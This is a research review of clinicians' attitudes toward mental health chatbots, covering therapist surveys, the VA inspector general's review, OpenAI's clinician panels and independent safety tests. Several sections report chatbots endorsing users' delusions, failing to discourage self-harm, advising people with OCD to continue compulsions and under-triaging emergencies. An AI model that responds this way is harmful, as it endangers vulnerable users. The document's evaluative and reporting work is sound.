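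The samples are small and come from different countries and years, so the table does not isolate the effect of wording. To do that, researchers would have to ask the same clinicians all the different questions. But the pattern makes sense, since a vaguer question lets respondents imagine a use they would be comfortable with. Wang and colleagues also provide a check on the Australian result. Their therapists had seen chatbots do well, on answers the researchers had screened for harmful content, and most still would not recommend them.

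### Randomised tests of short videos

No larger experiment appears to have tested whether a demonstration makes clinicians more willing to recommend a mental health chatbot. *Who Wants to Have an AI Therapist?* (Békés and Aafjes‐van Doorn, 2026) compares how far clinicians, patients and the public accept AI chatbots, AI avatars and video therapy, which is a different question. The closest experiments are on blended therapy, in which a therapist combines ordinary sessions with an online programme.

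Baumeister, Terhorst and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of an acceptance facilitating intervention on psychotherapists’ acceptance of blended therapy*, randomly assigned 284 German psychotherapists to one of two videos. One was a five-minute film promoting blended therapy, with a role-played session, an expert and a satisfied patient. The other was about therapists' workload. Acceptance of blended therapy was higher after the promotional film, but only by *d* = 0.27 (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.53). The corresponding figure for the Australian study, calculated in the same way from the spread of the ratings, is about 0.58. The Australian study had no comparison group, which may explain some of the difference. Baumeister and colleagues doubted that before-and-after ratings suit such short videos, and advised leaving substantial time between the ratings so that people do not simply remember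 their first answer.

The difference between the two groups of German therapists resembled the change among the Australians. Low acceptance was less common after the persuasive film (24%, against 40% in the other group), but high acceptance was only slightly more common (30% against 27%). Even this modest effect may be an overestimate, because Baumeister and colleagues analysed only people who watched to the end. About 21% of those assigned to the persuasive film did not finish it, compared with 8% in the other group, and sceptics may have been more likely to stop watching.

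*The Advantages and Disadvantages of Online and Blended Therapy* (Schuster, Pokorny and colleagues, 2018) tested a neutral eight-minute video on a random half of 95 Austrian psychotherapists. The video gave definitions and research findings, with no section on advantages or disadvantages. It had no detectable effect on attitudes, though the study was too small to rule out an effect as modest as the German one. If the two films' effects do differ, persuasion changes therapists' attitudes more than neutral information does.

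These researchers all measured clinicians' attitudes or intentions immediately after the video. None tracked how many clients the clinicians later advised to use the technology or what happened to those clients.

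## Clinicians who use ChatGPT at work

Many clinicians use ChatGPT in their own work. Some may go on to suggest it to patients, but using a tool at work is different from recommending it. A psychologist who asks ChatGPT to draft a treatment plan can spot errors and discard the draft, while a patient who asks it for help late at night usually has nobody checking the answers. The likely failures differ too. A draft may contain an invented fact, while a long conversation with a patient may feed a delusion or miss a plan for suicide. A clinician could use ChatGPT for letters every day and learn almost nothing about how it fails in those conversations.

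### The survey of 766 psychotherapy providers

Between January and March 2026, Blease, Hagström and colleagues surveyed 766 people in 30 countries who provide psychotherapy (*Generative AI Adoption in Psychotherapy Practice Among Mental Health Professionals*, 2026). Of these, 54.6% said they had deliberately used generative AI in their practice at least once. Among those users, 84.7% had used ChatGPT, or 46% of the whole sample.

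The most common purposes were treatment planning (175 people, 41.9% of users) and administrative tasks (173, 41.4%), which were effectively tied. Next came educational materials for clients (39.7%), reflection or supervision (32.5%) and session notes (30.6%). It is striking that so many clinicians use a general-purpose chatbot for a clinical decision. Blease and colleagues did not ask what clinicians typed in or whether they checked the output, so "treatment planning" could mean anything from asking for a list of sleep exercises to pasting in a case history.

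Respondents came from 30 countries, but 52.5% were from Germany and 11.4% from the United States, and 20 countries supplied fewer than ten people each. The researchers recruited through professional associations, mailing lists and contacts who passed the link on, so clinicians interested in AI were probably more likely to answer. The published confidence interval, 51.0% to 58.1%, doesn't account for this bias. The survey also counted any past use, so someone who tried ChatGPT once counts the same as someone who uses it daily.

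Only 18.3% of respondents had attended training on AI in the previous 12 months. Employers or professional organisations had encouraged 18.1% to use AI and prohibited 8.2% from using it, while roughly three-quarters reported neither. Charlotte Blease, who led the survey, told the trade publication ICT&health (*Half of psychotherapists use chatbots not built for therapy*, 2026) that 81% "have had no training whatsoever". Her claim goes further than the data, because the question covered only one year and the 81% includes people who had never used AI.

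Of the same respondents, 354 added comments. Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, found that commenters broadly accepted AI for documentation, educational materials and reflection on cases, but rejected it for therapy itself. About half of the commenters (187) had used AI in their practice, so the objections probably did not come only from people who avoid it. However, the researchers did not compare the views of users and non-users, so it is unclear whether those who used AI were more likely to approve of it.

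Some commenters made an exception, endorsing clients' use of a chatbot between sessions as long as it does not replace therapy. Commenters rarely mentioned treatment planning, although four in ten clinicians who used AI had used it for this. Blease and colleagues suspect that clinicians consider this use professionally borderline and are reluctant to disclose it. If so, clinicians separate paperwork from therapy less strictly in practice than their comments suggest.

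### Counsellors, social workers and a survey from Australia

The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP) surveyed its members in July and August 2024. According to BACP's *Artificial Intelligence and technology in therapy member survey report* (2025), 4,976 people replied, or 8.9% of those invited. Of these, 11.6% had knowingly used AI in their practice and 5.8% had used ChatGPT. But 2% said they had used a large language model in their "therapeutic practice", although ChatGPT is one. Some members may not have known the term, and others may have used ChatGPT for work they didn't consider therapeutic, such as writing a blog post.

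BACP asked the roughly 99 people in that 2% what they had used the chatbot for. About half had used it for suggestions on how to support clients. One person (1%) had used it to give clients somewhere to chat when the counsellor was unavailable.

A newer survey by a different British body, the National Counselling and Psychotherapy Society (NCPS, 2026), found that 58.7% of respondents used no AI-enabled tools and 0.9% used AI therapy apps. About 56% said that clients used AI for emotional support at least occasionally, but 75% did not ask clients about it, which left them little chance to recommend a chatbot or warn against one. In a 2026 survey by the American Psychological Association, a third of US psychologists said that patients use AI as a second therapist (Scientific American, *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*).

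Many US social workers use AI at work, but their professional association has campaigned to limit it. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Social Work Practice*, from the University of Texas's Moritz Center, surveyed 1,179 social workers with the National Association of Social Workers (NASW). *As AI Moves Into Therapy, Social Workers are Racing to Set Limits* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of them used AI in their current jobs, mostly for correspondence, reports and documentation. Some also described AI in tools for working with clients. In preliminary results from 860 respondents, published by the UT Austin School of Social Work, 30% said their department had no plan for adopting AI. Kyle Hillman, who directs legislative affairs for NASW's Illinois chapter, called AI "a tool, not a therapist", and NASW chapters have pressed for state laws that restrict AI in mental health care.

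An Australian survey suggests that some mental health clinicians use general-purpose AI in exchanges with clients. For *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians*, Johnson (2026) interviewed 12 clinicians and surveyed 278. The paper reports that 33.1% made "client-facing" use of AI daily, but this includes transcribing sessions and translating. On the narrower item, "chatting directly with a client", 9.4% reported daily use and another 17.3% weekly use. These answers could describe a client talking to a chatbot alone, a clinician supervising the exchange, or a clinician using AI to write messages. Of the 142 respondents who had used AI this way, 43.0% rated it better than a human and 36.6% worse.

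These numbers are high enough to be somewhat suspect. Johnson recruited partly through social media and offered a raffle for gift cards, whereas Blease and colleagues avoided social media because bots might fill in the survey. Johnson did exclude anyone who finished in under three minutes. The Australian respondents were also younger, with a mean age of 36, compared with 48 in the 30-country survey.

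Clinicians who have felt better after talking to ChatGPT may well find it easier to suggest to clients. In Johnson's interviews, a burned-out counsellor described venting to ChatGPT: "it validated me. It's really good." Another interviewee, a psychologist, welcomed the idea that clients could turn to AI for "additional support while seeing me". In the survey, 16.2% used AI daily for their own emotional support, but Johnson did not test whether clinicians who use AI for themselves are more likely to suggest it.

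| Survey | Respondents | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACP | 4,976 British counsellors and therapists, 2024 | AI knowingly used in practice | 11.6% |
| NCPS | British counsellors and therapists, 2026 | At least one AI-enabled tool | 41.3% |
| Blease and colleagues | 766 psychotherapy providers, 2026 | Generative AI, at least once ever | 54.6% |
| Moritz Center | 1,179 US social workers, 2026 | AI in their current job | Nearly two-thirds |
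| Johnson | 278 Australian clinicians, 2025–26 | Daily administrative or support use | 43.5% |

The definitions and samples differ too much for the table to show a trend. None of these shares measures how many clinicians recommend chatbots to patients.

### Psychiatrists who see promise and want regulation

More than 2,000 psychiatrists in the United States and Canada answered an American Psychiatric Association survey in January 2026. According to *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026), majorities thought AI would be useful for treating anxiety (59%), depression (54%) and addiction (51%), but 59% thought it would not be useful for eating disorders. Most also wanted the FDA to clear AI therapy apps (77%) and wanted evidence-based standards for mental health apps (86%).

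These answers are consistent, because the psychiatrists were judging what AI might do for a disorder, and a person can expect a new drug to work and still want a regulator to examine it first. The question about usefulness covered "AI" in general, so the answers do not support sending a patient with depression to ChatGPT. Opinion on AI-assisted treatment was split, with 40% calling it riskier than traditional methods and 38% expecting it to make professionals more effective. Half of the psychiatrists predicted that AI would worsen mental health in society.

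The American Psychiatric Association has published two sets of figures from the same survey on psychiatrists' own use of AI. In its April release, 26% used AI for note-taking and 16% for administrative tasks. In its June infographic, *AI in Psychiatric Practice* (2026), the figures were 20% and 12%, and 40% had not used AI in their practice. Both April figures are about 1.3 times the June ones, and neither document explains the difference.

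The June and April figures may differ because respondents could tick several answers. The June figures would then be shares of all ticks, and the April figures shares of people. Multiplying the 40% by 1.3 gives 52%, which would match the April statement that "most psychiatrists do not use AI" in their practice. This explanation is inferred from the arithmetic, but it accounts for all the published numbers. Until the association confirms it, the safest reading is that between a fifth and a quarter of the psychiatrists used AI for notes.

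### What clinicians' own experience can show

Some clinicians base public arguments on what they have seen at work. In BACP's press release *Therapists warn of dangers as children turn to AI*, Debbie Keenan, a therapist at a secondary school in Wales, says she sees more young people turning to AI for advice and to diagnose themselves with conditions such as ADHD. Another therapist, Amanda MacDonald, says AI tools have advised people with obsessive-compulsive disorder to continue their compulsions. The psychiatrist Allen Frances, who chaired the task force for DSM-IV, the fourth edition of American psychiatry's diagnostic manual, stated his concern in the title of a 2025 journal article, *Warning: AI chatbots will soon dominate psychotherapy*.

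By contrast, *The big issue*, an article in a BACP magazine, cites mounting evidence that AI can help, although one of its main examples is Therabot, a purpose-built chatbot from Dartmouth College.

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a chatbot can give a certain kind of bad advice, and Sharon Maxwell's screenshots were reason enough for NEDA to take Tessa down. Clinicians can also explain problems with advice that a layperson would miss. For example, giving in to a compulsion brings relief, so a user with obsessive-compulsive disorder may be grateful for advice that keeps the disorder going. Researchers can turn MacDonald's observation into a test by giving chatbots cases of the disorder and counting how often they recommend giving in to the compulsion.

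Even experienced clinicians can't tell from their own practice how often chatbots cause harm, because they hear only from people who are in therapy and mention using one. They miss people who felt better after a week with ChatGPT and never booked an appointment, and people who got worse and told nobody. It is also hard to judge whether a chatbot caused a particular harm. One clinician in the 30-country survey attributed a client's hospital admission partly to reliance on AI, but nobody can observe what would have happened to that client without it. Frances's standing is a reason to take seriously the forecast about the profession in his title, but the forecast is not safety data.

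These limits also apply to surveys of thousands of therapists. BACP polled 2,980 therapists in September 2025. Among those who work with under-18s, 38% had clients who sought mental health guidance from AI, and 19% of therapists reported that children had received harmful advice. The second figure is a share of therapists, so it does not mean that 19% of children were harmed.

Suppose that both percentages have the same base. Then half of the therapists whose young clients used AI knew of at least one harmful reply. If each of those therapists had one such client, half of the children received harmful advice. If each had ten, and the risk to each child was independent, the share *p* follows from:

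(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.5

This gives *p* ≈ 7%. The same survey result therefore fits very different rates of harm, and even 7% would be alarming. To narrow the range, BACP would have to ask each therapist how many young clients had used AI and how many of those had received harmful advice, though the answers would still leave out clients who said nothing.

### Permission without monitoring at Veterans Affairs

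An employer's permission gives a tool more authority than one clinician's use of it does. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) allows staff in its health service, the Veterans Health Administration, to use two general-purpose chat tools with patients' information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Staff can use the output to support medical decisions and copy it into a patient's record.

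In January 2026 the VA Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, warned that this posed a potential risk to patients. Its short memorandum, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that the health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. The officials who introduced the tools had not coordinated with the National Center for Patient Safety, which helps oversee the service's safety programmes. The inspectors said that without a formal mechanism, the service could not detect patterns of error and use them to make the tools safer.

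The final report, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. Staff had shared 135 prompts (instructions for the chatbot) in an internal app. The inspectors classed 79 as clinical, most of them for writing notes. The department had classed another tool that drafts notes, Ambient AI Scribe, as "high-impact", which requires testing before deployment and continued monitoring. It had not classed the chat tools that way, although staff used them for similar work. The department's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a chat tool composes new text, such as an entry in a medical record, instead of finding existing pages.

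They also searched the safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for any mention of AI and found none. This is very weak evidence of safety. The system had no category for AI, and the department could not identify which records AI had helped to write. A safety manager might file an error under what happened to the patient and never learn that a chatbot had been involved. Nor did anyone know how often staff used the tools for clinical work, so no one could have calculated a rate of harm even if the harms had been counted.

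The department's leaders based their approach on federal policy, under which agencies had to remove unnecessary bureaucracy around AI. One leader described the guidance as pushing risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level". In practice, this left much of the responsibility with individual clinicians. The policy also required precautions in proportion to the risk, and the inspectors thought the department had neglected them.

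The permission covers staff use at work and is not an endorsement of ChatGPT as support for veterans. The inspectors used Copilot Chat to help review interview transcripts and other material for the report. They used peer-reviewed prompts and checked the output against the originals, whereas a veteran in distress has no comparable way to check a chatbot's reply.

After the January memorandum, the department gave the patient safety centre a seat on an AI committee and began adding an AI category to the reporting system. Staff already have the chat tools, and the department has agreed to write guidance on their clinical use, testing and monitoring, with a target date of April 2027.

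## OpenAI's clinician panels and independent tests

Companies that sell chatbots also consult clinicians and publicise it. OpenAI has asked hundreds of physicians and psychologists to help improve ChatGPT's replies, and a small council advises it on well-being. Their work has probably made ChatGPT safer. But helping to improve ChatGPT does not mean that these clinicians recommend it for mental health, and OpenAI has not claimed that they do.

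### What the panels did

Most of the clinical advice comes from OpenAI's Global Physician Network. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the network as nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them worked on mental health in the months before October 2025. Each wrote ideal replies, analysed or rated ChatGPT's replies, or gave general advice, so the group may include people who rated hundreds of replies and people who only commented on the overall approach.

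The Expert Council on Well-Being and AI is much smaller. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* counted eight members at its launch in October 2025, while OpenAI's page, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), lists six. Most of the six do research on psychology and technology, and the only physician is a former paediatrician. One headline about the launch read *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*. Before the council was set up, some members had helped OpenAI decide which parental controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents of a teenager in distress.

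Physicians also helped develop ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT where users can connect medical records and wellness apps. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), more than 260 physicians gave feedback on replies over 600,000 times in two years. Physicians also wrote the criteria for HealthBench, which OpenAI uses to grade answers to health questions. OpenAI does not intend ChatGPT Health for diagnosis or treatment.

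OpenAI did not say in its announcements whether it paid any of these people. It probably paid the physicians, because giving feedback 2,300 times is a lot of work, but that is a guess. It also did not mention any power for them to stop a release. When it introduced the council, OpenAI wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

The one reported clash between OpenAI and its council was over erotica rather than therapy. In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on a planned "adult mode", and the members unanimously objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. They argued that AI erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would get around the age checks. OpenAI shelved the plan in March, after staff and investors had also objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI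 shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The council's objection may have helped stop the release, but it is unclear whether it would have been enough alone.

### How OpenAI measured the October 2025 update

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. It had first written detailed guides to good and bad replies, and outside experts reviewed the guides. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) compares the updated model with the 15 August version.

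OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to draw a bad reply. Improvement is easier to see on these than on ordinary conversations, nearly all of which the model may already handle well. OpenAI acknowledges that the failure rates therefore do not apply to typical use. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies from the new model and older ones and judged which were undesirable. An automated grader scored the August and October versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. OpenAI also estimated how much the rate of bad replies had fallen in real use.

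| Area | Fall in undesired replies since GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Automated score, August to October | Estimated fall in bad replies in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 50% to 97% | About 80% |

OpenAI opened its announcement with the 65% to 80% figure from real use. The clinicians' figures are lower, but they compare the update with GPT-4o, an older model, so the table can't show whether the clinicians were stricter than the automated grader.

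The reductions are also relative, and OpenAI's announcement omits the starting rate. A 52% reduction would leave clinicians objecting to 24% of replies about suicide if they had objected to half of GPT-4o's, but to only about 5% if they had objected to a tenth. The automated scores are more useful here because OpenAI gave the figures before and after. On suicide and self-harm, the new version still failed 9% of the difficult conversations, down from 23%.

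Clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each clinician accepted half of the replies, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54, which is moderate. If each accepted 80%, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI did not report the acceptance rate, so its raters may have agreed reasonably well or hardly more than by chance.

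Clinicians outside OpenAI's panel also disagree in this way. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had 27 clinicians rate how concerning chatbot replies were. The correlation between two clinicians rating the same reply was only 0.41. Whether clinicians approve a reply therefore depends a good deal on which clinicians a company asks.

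OpenAI also estimated how many users show signs of serious trouble. In a given week, about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million regular users at the time, according to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*, so the number with signs of suicidal planning or intent was roughly

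800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

The corresponding number for psychosis or mania is about 560,000. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. If the earlier 0.15% share had stayed the same, it would represent 1.35 million people.

These estimates are shaky because such conversations are so rare that small errors matter. If OpenAI's detection system wrongly flagged 7 in every 10,000 users, those errors would account for nearly half of the 0.15%. The system could also miss people who only hint at their plans. A New York Times investigation, quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, reported that some professionals think OpenAI is understating the risk, since 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. OpenAI's percentages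 count people who seem to be in trouble, whether or not ChatGPT made their condition worse.

### Independent tests with short cases

Many independent tests use vignettes, short written cases that researchers send to a chatbot as a single message. In *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs in Response to High-Risk Mental Health*, Shah, Gupta and colleagues (2025) sent six models statements that a panel of therapists considered clear emergencies. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 8B and a version of Grok. GPT-4.1 expressed empathy in every reply but named the danger in fewer than half, whereas Claude 3.7 always named it. When a user reported voices commanding "awful things", GPT-4.1 apologised, replied that it was "unable to provide the support you need" and suggested a professional. Each model gave only 30 replies, and all six are now out of date.

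ChatGPT Health had its first independent safety test within days of its launch. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 vignettes, each in 16 variations, and asked how urgently the patient needed care. The product was running on a version of GPT-5 mini. In 52% of replies to clear emergencies, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

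The widely repeated 52% figure comes from just two scenarios, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 28 of 32 replies about asthma and 5 of 32 about diabetes. It made no such mistake in 128 replies in a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection. Pooling all six emergencies would lower the rate to 17%, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers choose. The asthma result is still alarming, because the model identified an early sign of respiratory failure in its explanation and then advised waiting.

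Ramaswamy and colleagues tried 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and a banner linking to 988, the US crisis line, appeared for only four. One 27-year-old patient had thought about taking pills. The banner appeared in all 16 variations of this case, but in none once the researchers added normal blood test results. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, the senior author Girish Nadkarni calls the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk", because they appeared more reliably for people who had not described a method than for those who had.

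The written advice in the pills case was better than the banner's record suggests. ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours whether or not the test results were included, and the physicians had marked that advice as acceptable. But someone who is suicidal at night may need a phone number to call more than a doctor's appointment.

A newer model did better in a different test. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 7 of 150 respiratory cases, including 4 of the 50 high-risk ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 made more of these mistakes. The ChatGPT Health test used different cases, so comparing the two rates doesn't show how much ChatGPT improved. Respiratory cases also can't show whether the crisis banner now works.

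In the largest recent audit, *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) examined which treatments models recommend and whether the answer depends on who is asking. They wrote 19 vignettes, each in three versions, as a clinician, a relative or the affected person might describe the problem. They combined each version with five questions and sent every combination three times to 41 models, which produced 35,055 replies. They used no answer key because experts often disagree about treatment, so the audit describes what models recommend but gives no failure rate.

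Models advised seeing a professional in 95% of replies to patients and relatives, and in 66% of replies to clinicians. They suggested an average of 1.6 treatments or resources for ordinary stress, compared with 11.8 across all the vignettes, so they did not treat every problem as a disorder. When asked simply what they would recommend for binge-eating disorder, models included lisdexamfetamine, the only drug the FDA has approved for it, in 92% of replies to clinicians and 18% of replies to patients.

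A clinician who tests a chatbot with a summary written like a medical chart may therefore see quite different advice from what a patient would get. Some of the difference comes from the vignettes themselves, because the clinician's version named the diagnosis for all 17 disorders, while the patient's version named it for only seven. Flathers and colleagues also sent their questions directly to the models, without the safety features and memory that companies add to their consumer apps.

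### What short cases miss

Some harm builds up over a long conversation and can't be seen in a single message, so the National Academy of Medicine's panel wanted developers to limit long conversations. For example, it is kind to reassure someone that their fear is understandable, but repeating this every hour may keep an obsession going.

Weilnhammer and colleagues looked for this pattern in 810 simulated conversations, each up to ten exchanges long, with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3.1, and two versions each of Claude, Gemini and Grok. One language model played a user with depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment, and another rated the chatbot's replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Newer versions were generally safer than older ones, except for Grok. The study is independent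 of OpenAI, but one of its two lead researchers works at Microsoft AI.

Concern rose as the conversations went on, most steeply with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. The design may explain some of this rise, because the simulated user was trying to provoke a failure and ended the conversation when it got one. That would raise the scores of final replies even if length itself did no harm.

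*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead used real conversations from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm linked to chatbots. It gave models each conversation up to a certain message and had another model judge the next reply. In these very difficult conversations, GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion, in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o.

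Moore and colleagues' main test gave the models up to 20 messages at a time. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which the models failed to discourage self-harm in reply to suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Even a test with 20 messages can therefore make a chatbot look safer than it is. These rates do not apply to suicidal users in general, because the researchers chose conversations that had gone badly. The models also had to continue conversations that other chatbots had already shaped, and they might have steered those conversations differently from the start.

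The 41.1% can be consistent with OpenAI's October 2025 report that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations, because the long-conversation results that OpenAI displayed came from users asking for instructions for suicide or self-harm. A chatbot can refuse every such request and still do little to discourage someone who never makes one.

OpenAI has since acknowledged that danger can emerge gradually. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next for a limited time. Psychiatrists and psychologists from OpenAI's network advised on when ChatGPT should create a note and how long the note should be used. In internal tests, the rate of safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%, but OpenAI again did not report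 the starting rate. Moore and colleagues tested models outside the ChatGPT app, so their results do not show whether safety summaries help.

Researchers know even less about teenagers. As *SAFE-Teen* (2026) points out, most mental health tests with longer conversations simulate adults in crisis.

Lawsuits may eventually add evidence from real conversations by establishing what ChatGPT wrote to particular people and perhaps whether it contributed to their deaths. Scientific American's *OpenAI Would Like You to Share Your Health Data* reports that several people, including at least two teenagers, have died by suicide after interacting with ChatGPT. In February 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a court had combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgement until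 the facts emerge in court.

### Better replies and the appearance of approval

OpenAI has a reasonable case for consulting clinicians. People already bring health problems to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten of these conversations take place outside normal clinic hours. If clinicians can make ChatGPT's replies safer, users benefit whether or not the profession approves of the product.

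There is also good evidence that the replies have improved. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians compared the models' answers to health questions with answers that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher, including on catching warning signs. OpenAI ran this comparison, and it covered health in general, but outsiders have found improvement in mental health too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that a laboratory at MIT found GPT-5 significantly better in simulated crises, though still weak when users felt addicted to chatbots. Nobody has tested how much of the improvement is due to the clinicians, because OpenAI was changing its models in other ways at the same time.

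Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research by OpenAI and MIT in which the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since people who are already struggling may use ChatGPT more. OpenAI's safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI did not act on the suggestion until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

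The main objection to the panels is that the public may mistake advice for endorsement. OpenAI put its work with "more than 170 mental health experts" at the top of its October announcement, and a reader could easily conclude that 170 experts consider ChatGPT safe. According to OpenAI, the clinicians observed that the new model responded better than earlier ones, but a reply can be much better than GPT-4o's and still be one that a therapist would not want a patient to read. The clinicians' work is closer to writing instructions for safer use than to recommending the product, though they advised the company rather than patients.

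Some critics think OpenAI brought in clinicians far too late. An opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025) argues that OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 without the stress and field testing it needed to be safe for the public. A clinician who agrees could still help OpenAI, because refusing would not take ChatGPT off the market and might leave its replies worse.

OpenAI could better distinguish its advisers' advice from their approval by disclosing what it pays them, what share of replies they still find unacceptable, and what they object to. The public learned of the council's unanimous objection to adult mode from the Wall Street Journal. Clinicians may also have objected privately to the mental health work, so the lack of reported dissent is weak evidence that they approved of the result.

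## The American Psychological Association's advisory and patient guide

In November 2025, a month after OpenAI publicised the work of clinicians advising the company, the American Psychological Association issued a health advisory to the public. The association told people not to rely on ChatGPT and similar products for psychotherapy, but accepted that they might be appropriate as an addition to therapy. It also acknowledged that the studies showing possible benefits had not included general-purpose chatbots. In June 2026, the association published a survey of psychologists and a guide for patients on using chatbots more safely.

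### Who wrote the advisory and which products it covers

The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) names a panel of 15 experts. Twelve have posts at universities or colleges. Four have posts at companies: Alison Cerezo of mpathic, David Cox of Mosaic Pediatric Therapy, Don Grant of Newport Healthcare and Ernest Wayde, who founded Wayde AI. One of these four also has an academic post.

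The advisory contains no conflict-of-interest statement, although the panel asks researchers to support mechanisms that keep independent research free from such conflicts. Working for a company doesn't make someone's advice wrong, and the panel did call for strict controls on the industry, including independent audits before companies release mental health products and a ban on chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. But it judged some purpose-built products more favorably than ChatGPT, and readers cannot tell whether any member had a financial interest in such products.

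The panel considered only products that consumers use themselves, so it left out software for clinicians and treatments the FDA has authorised. It sorted the rest into three categories:

| Category | Examples | The panel's view of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose generative AI chatbots | ChatGPT, Character.AI | Little or none |
| Wellness apps that use generative AI | Sonia, Woebot | Some draw on evidence-based theories, while others are less transparent |
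| Wellness apps without AI | Mindfulness apps, symptom trackers | Some can be safe and beneficial when people use them as intended |

The panel's categories are a little untidy. It lists Woebot as an example of a generative AI app, although it notes that Woebot's maker describes it as rule-based. It also puts Character.AI, a companion service, in the same category as ChatGPT. The panel wrote that general-purpose products had "little to no" expert input, which was hard to defend for ChatGPT once OpenAI had consulted more than 170 clinicians. Its claim that evidence was lacking was better supported.

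### What the panel asks of clinicians

The advisory makes eight recommendations, with separate instructions for users, parents, developers, policymakers and others. Six of the eight include instructions for clinicians.

| Recommendation | What clinicians should do |
|---|---|
| Do not rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychotherapy | Ask patients about their use, discuss safer ways to use the tools, and review the advice patients get from them |
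| Prevent unhealthy relationships and dependency | Help patients set limits on how and when they use chatbots |
| Protect privacy | Explain what is unsafe to share and how to delete data |
| Protect users from misinformation, bias and false claims | Warn patients that a chatbot may give inaccurate diagnoses and that calling itself a "therapist" gives it no credibility |
| Safeguard children, teenagers and vulnerable people | Screen for specific risks, such as reassurance-seeking in obsessive-compulsive disorder |
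| Teach people how AI works | Learn about the apps patients use and the research behind them |
| Fund and carry out rigorous research | No separate instruction |
| Do not let AI distract from fixing access to care | No separate instruction, but training programmes should cover AI |

Asking patients is the easiest of these tasks to start with, but most respondents to the National Counselling and Psychotherapy Society's survey did not do it. A psychologist who follows the whole list also has to screen vulnerable patients repeatedly, check what their chatbots have told them and keep up with products that change every few months. The panel describes many clinicians as "currently ill-equipped to advise patients on the AI products they are using". It wants professional organisations and health systems to train them, which will take time.

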